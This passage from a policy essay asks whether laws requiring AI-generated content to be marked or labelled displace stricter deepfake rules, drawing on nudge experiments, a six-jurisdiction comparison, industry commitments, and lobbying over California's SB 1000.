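The second and third rows come from one experiment, in which neither difference was statistically significant by the usual standard. Together, the experiments leave little doubt that the effect exists. A nudge on an unrelated subject, retirement savings, had no effect, which rules out a general reluctance to introduce two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not make people less willing to introduce the nudge afterwards. The policy graduates showed the effect despite their expertise, and over half of them had held jobs that influenced public policy.

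In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when it came first and 60% when the nudge came first. Support rose to 72% when they told participants how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, and to 73% when they explained instead that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message reduced support for the nudge. The researchers concluded that people want to believe in a painless remedy, and that timely information makes that belief harder to hold. But in the earlier experiments, even participants who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to introduce it when the nudge was available.

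### From carbon taxes to deepfakes

The retirement nudge suggests that a mild policy displaces a strong one only when people think both address the same problem. Labels and bans on election deepfakes both aim to stop voters from being fooled. Labels have less in common with bans on nudification tools, because most people can see that a labelled image still shows the woman naked. The experiments therefore give more reason to expect labelling to displace stricter rules in election law than in the law on sexual images.

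A carbon tax would also cost the participants money, which gave them a motive to look for an excuse to oppose it. Most voters wouldn't notice any cost from a takedown duty or a ban on nudification tools. Legislators may have other motives, such as pleasing AI companies or avoiding a free-speech lawsuit, but the experiments didn't test those.

Participants also made imaginary decisions minutes after reading about both policies, whereas a legislature may return to a subject years later, after a scandal and with different members. As a rough illustration, suppose that a takedown duty has a 60% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, and that a labelling law reduces this chance in the same proportion as the nudge reduced support for the tax. The fall in support from 61% to 43% would bring the chance down to about 42%, just above the 41% threshold below which a mandate that overlaps with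 the duty leaves people worse off. The fall from 45% to 26% would bring it down to about 35%, which is below that threshold. A mandate that complemented the duty would be worth having in both cases, because its threshold was only 23%.

The remedy from the climate experiment should apply to labelling laws better than its numbers do. Legislators who pass a labelling law can say in the same debate how little they expect it to achieve against people who avoid marks. In the experiment, this kind of honesty restored support for the strong policy without reducing support for the mild one.

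### The order in which governments acted

If governments considered labelling rules sufficient, places that had adopted them would have few stricter rules. The table compares six jurisdictions. Dates for California and the TAKE IT DOWN Act show when the laws were signed. Other dates show when rules took effect, unless the table says otherwise.

| Jurisdiction | Marking or labelling duties | Stricter rules on deepfakes |
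|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, adopted in mid-2024; duties from August 2026, or December 2026 for marking by existing systems | Directive on violence against women, adopted May 2024; ban on nudification tools, December 2026 |
| US federal law | No general duty; voluntary commitments from July 2023 | Ruling that robocall law covers AI voices, February 2024; TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 |
| California | SB 942, September 2024; AB 853, October 2025; SB 1000, September 2026 | Laws on election and sexual deepfakes, October 2019; more on both, September 2024; wider liability for sexual deepfakes, October 2025 |
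| China | Labels on synthetic audio and video, January 2020; broader rules, January 2023 and September 2025 | Ban on using synthetic audio and video for fake news, January 2020; civil protection against forged likenesses, January 2021 |
| India | February 2026 | 24-hour removal of intimate images, including altered ones, 2021; shorter deadlines, February 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No general duty | Offence of sharing fake intimate images, January 2024; offence of creating them, February 2026; 48-hour removal rule, 2026 |

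All four jurisdictions with a labelling mandate also have stricter rules, so a mandate doesn't prevent such rules, though it could still delay or weaken them. Governments that worry about deepfakes are likely to pass both kinds of law, so the two would appear together even if each labelling law made the next ban somewhat harder to pass. Measuring that effect would require knowing what the same government would have done without the mandate.

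The EU is the best example for both sides. The European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, in 2021, required disclosure of deepfakes but did not prohibit them. The ban on nudification tools came five years later, after the Grok scandal. The disclosure rule may have made legislators feel in those years that they had dealt with deepfakes. But convincing nudification tools were much less widespread in 2021, so legislators may not have thought of a ban.

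Events in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the idea that labelling rules displace stricter ones. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* reports that one law both postponed the marking duty for existing systems and banned nudification tools. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. One of the two members who steered it through Parliament boasted of "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while the other was proud that Parliament had fought for the ban. A scandal had changed what legislators wanted, regardless of the Act's existing labelling rules.

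California also combined marking with penalties. On 19 September 2024, Governor Newsom signed SB 942 together with two bills against sexual deepfakes. Ten days later he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and in his announcement he listed watermarking among the AI measures he had already signed. This is close to what the displacement argument predicts, because he pointed to a mild law while rejecting a strict one. But his list also included the laws against deepfakes, and SB 1047 dealt with catastrophic risks that watermarks could not address, so he might well have vetoed it even if he had signed fewer AI measures.

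China and India provide less evidence because each introduced marking and stricter rules in the same documents, leaving no period in which marking could reduce pressure for stricter rules. China's government also depends less on public pressure, and in a democracy marking is supposed to make stricter rules less likely by reducing that pressure.

The United States and the United Kingdom passed strict laws on sexual images without a general labelling mandate. A country can therefore punish people who share fake nude images, or require platforms to remove them, without first requiring labels. We can't tell from these two cases whether a labelling mandate would have prevented the stricter laws.

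Many of the stricter rules in the table concern sexual images. By contrast, most American states with election deepfake laws allow a deepfake that carries a disclaimer, so these laws use a label in place of a ban. One explanation is that the option of labelling made legislators less likely to choose a ban. Another is that they feared courts would strike down a ban under the First Amendment, and chose a rule they thought would survive. It is hard to tell which is right from the text of a law, but legislative records might help if they show that a bill began as a ban and the disclaimer was added after lobbying or after legal advice.

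### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would, among other things, develop watermarks or provenance systems for AI-generated audio and images. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so on paper they were a stopgap and not a replacement for legislation.

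Congress did not turn the companies' voluntary commitments into a marking mandate. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told agencies to develop standards for labelling synthetic content and encouraged other countries to support similar commitments. When President Trump revoked the order in 2025, little that was binding remained. His administration did keep an interest in detection. As Nemecek and colleagues note, its AI Action Plan calls for the standards agency NIST to turn a deepfake evaluation programme into a guideline and a voluntary benchmark. But the commitments can't have satisfied everyone, because California turned a similar promise into law fourteen months after the companies made it. One would expect this from Dana and Nadler's finding, since it is hard to argue that a law requiring companies to mark their output is unreasonable once leading companies say they can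 do it.

Twenty companies signed a second agreement at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. They promised to work on provenance and detection, and to respond appropriately to deceptive election content on their platforms. They did not promise to remove all of it, and the agreement had no penalties.

If the companies hoped to forestall legislation, they had mixed success. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved one bill to ban deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates and another to require disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements. Congress passed neither. The ban's failure is consistent with displacement, but the disclaimer bill failed too, which suggests a general reluctance to regulate political speech. The promises the companies made in Munich did not satisfy California's legislators, who passed three laws restricting election deepfakes seven months later, in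 September. Courts later blocked two of them.

### Lobbying over SB 1000

The record on SB 1000 shows what companies want from a marking law once they accept that one is coming. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2026 that it would support the bill if the author amended it. TechNet called visible labels "unfeasible" and praised the bill for favouring hidden marks over them. It asked for an exemption for sales to businesses, more freedom to use data from the verification tools, and a rule making licensees directly responsible for their own compliance.

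The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), which campaigns on technology's effects on democracy, also said it would support the bill if it were amended. It welcomed extending the law to small AI companies. But it wanted to keep the visible label as an option for users, because that is the easiest way for consumers to see where content came from. It also objected that the bill left minor modifications out of the provenance record.

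Each side got some of what it wanted. The final law, as Morrison Foerster describes it, has no option for a visible label and still excludes minor modifications, both losses for CITED. Licensees now have their own duties after a provider notifies them of a violation, which is close to what TechNet requested. But the law covers small companies, strictly limits the use of personal data from verification tools, and narrows the exemption for media companies to video games. In June, after negotiations with the industry, the bill's author had agreed to leave that exemption unchanged.

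The outcome supports one part of the displacement argument, because the trade association preferred the form of marking that users are least likely to notice, and the legislature agreed. But Becker had his own reason for dropping visible labels, which was that people might trust unlabelled content. Companies have also resisted parts of the mandate that they found burdensome. Nemecek and colleagues quote an industry objection to AB 853 that provenance data can degrade "for benign technical reasons". Companies that saw marking mainly as a cheap way to avoid stricter rules would have less reason to argue over the details, though they might accept the principle and still try to bargain down the cost.

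None of this shows that TechNet supported marking in order to avoid a ban. A better test is whether the companies that favour marks also oppose stricter rules, and the evidence doesn't suggest that they simply support one to avoid the other. Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act. However, that law mainly burdens platforms and users, so a company that makes image generators might support it and still oppose a ban on tools. The most active opponents of stricter rules have been X and xAI, which sued over election deepfake laws and over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. xAI has the most to gain from offering labels in exchange for fewer bans, but it has shown little interest in doing so and has not signed the European Code.

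### Marking as a first step

A marking rule might instead make stricter rules more likely. It requires a legislature to define synthetic media, appoints an authority to enforce the definition, and makes companies build systems that the authority can inspect. A later ban can use all three. Legislators could also use the estimates that Susser and colleagues propose to see how much synthetic media is in circulation. If labels appear everywhere and people are still harmed, a government can no longer say it is waiting to see whether labels work.

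Telephone calls are the clearest example. Regulators were not satisfied with signing and later added blocking and tracing duties. Signing gave them better information about who was responsible, and false signatures were a new violation they could punish. But the public strongly supported action against robocalls throughout, so regulators might have added these duties anyway.

The EU's ban on nudification tools partly fits the same pattern, because it uses the AI Act's definitions and authorities and follows its system of fines. Article 50 contributed little to this, however, because the Act would have had all these institutions for high-risk AI systems even without rules on deepfakes. In California, the marking law has led mostly to more marking, as one would expect from the ratchet. The state's first laws against deepfakes came five years before its first marking law, so they cannot have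 depended on it.

In its first years, a labelling mandate may reduce the pressure for a ban, then make a ban easier to write and enforce once a scandal revives that pressure. If so, a study of only the first two years would find that labelling made a ban less likely, while a study of only the tenth year might find the reverse.

### Evidence that would separate the two

American states offer the best natural comparison, because they adopt similar laws at different times. Researchers could check whether states become less likely to pass a ban after they pass a labelling law, compared with states that have not yet passed one. But there are only fifty states. Suppose that half have a labelling law, and that over a few years 20% of those pass a ban, against 30% of the others. The standard error of the difference would be about 12 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of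 10. States that pass labelling laws also differ from the rest in ways that affect how likely they are to pass bans. Comparing states where a labelling bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed would reduce this problem, but would leave even fewer cases.

Legislative records could show more about whether labelling laws affect later bans. If labelling laws make bans less likely, we would expect opponents of a ban to cite the existing law in their testimony, and undecided legislators to give the same reason when they explain their votes. If labelling laws make bans more likely, we would expect later bans to borrow their definitions, and sponsors to cite evidence obtained from the required marks. An example of either would be informative even if there were too few laws for statistical analysis.

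Researchers could also adapt the carbon tax experiments at little cost. They would ask voters and state legislators whether they support a ban on election deepfakes and, separately, a ban on nudification tools. Before asking, they would tell a random half that their state already requires AI companies to mark their output. They would also randomize, independently, who is told how few deceptive deepfakes reach viewers with a label. If the climate results carry over, hearing about the labelling law should reduce support for the election ban but have little effect on support for the nudification ban. The effect should be much smaller among people who know how rarely the labels appear.
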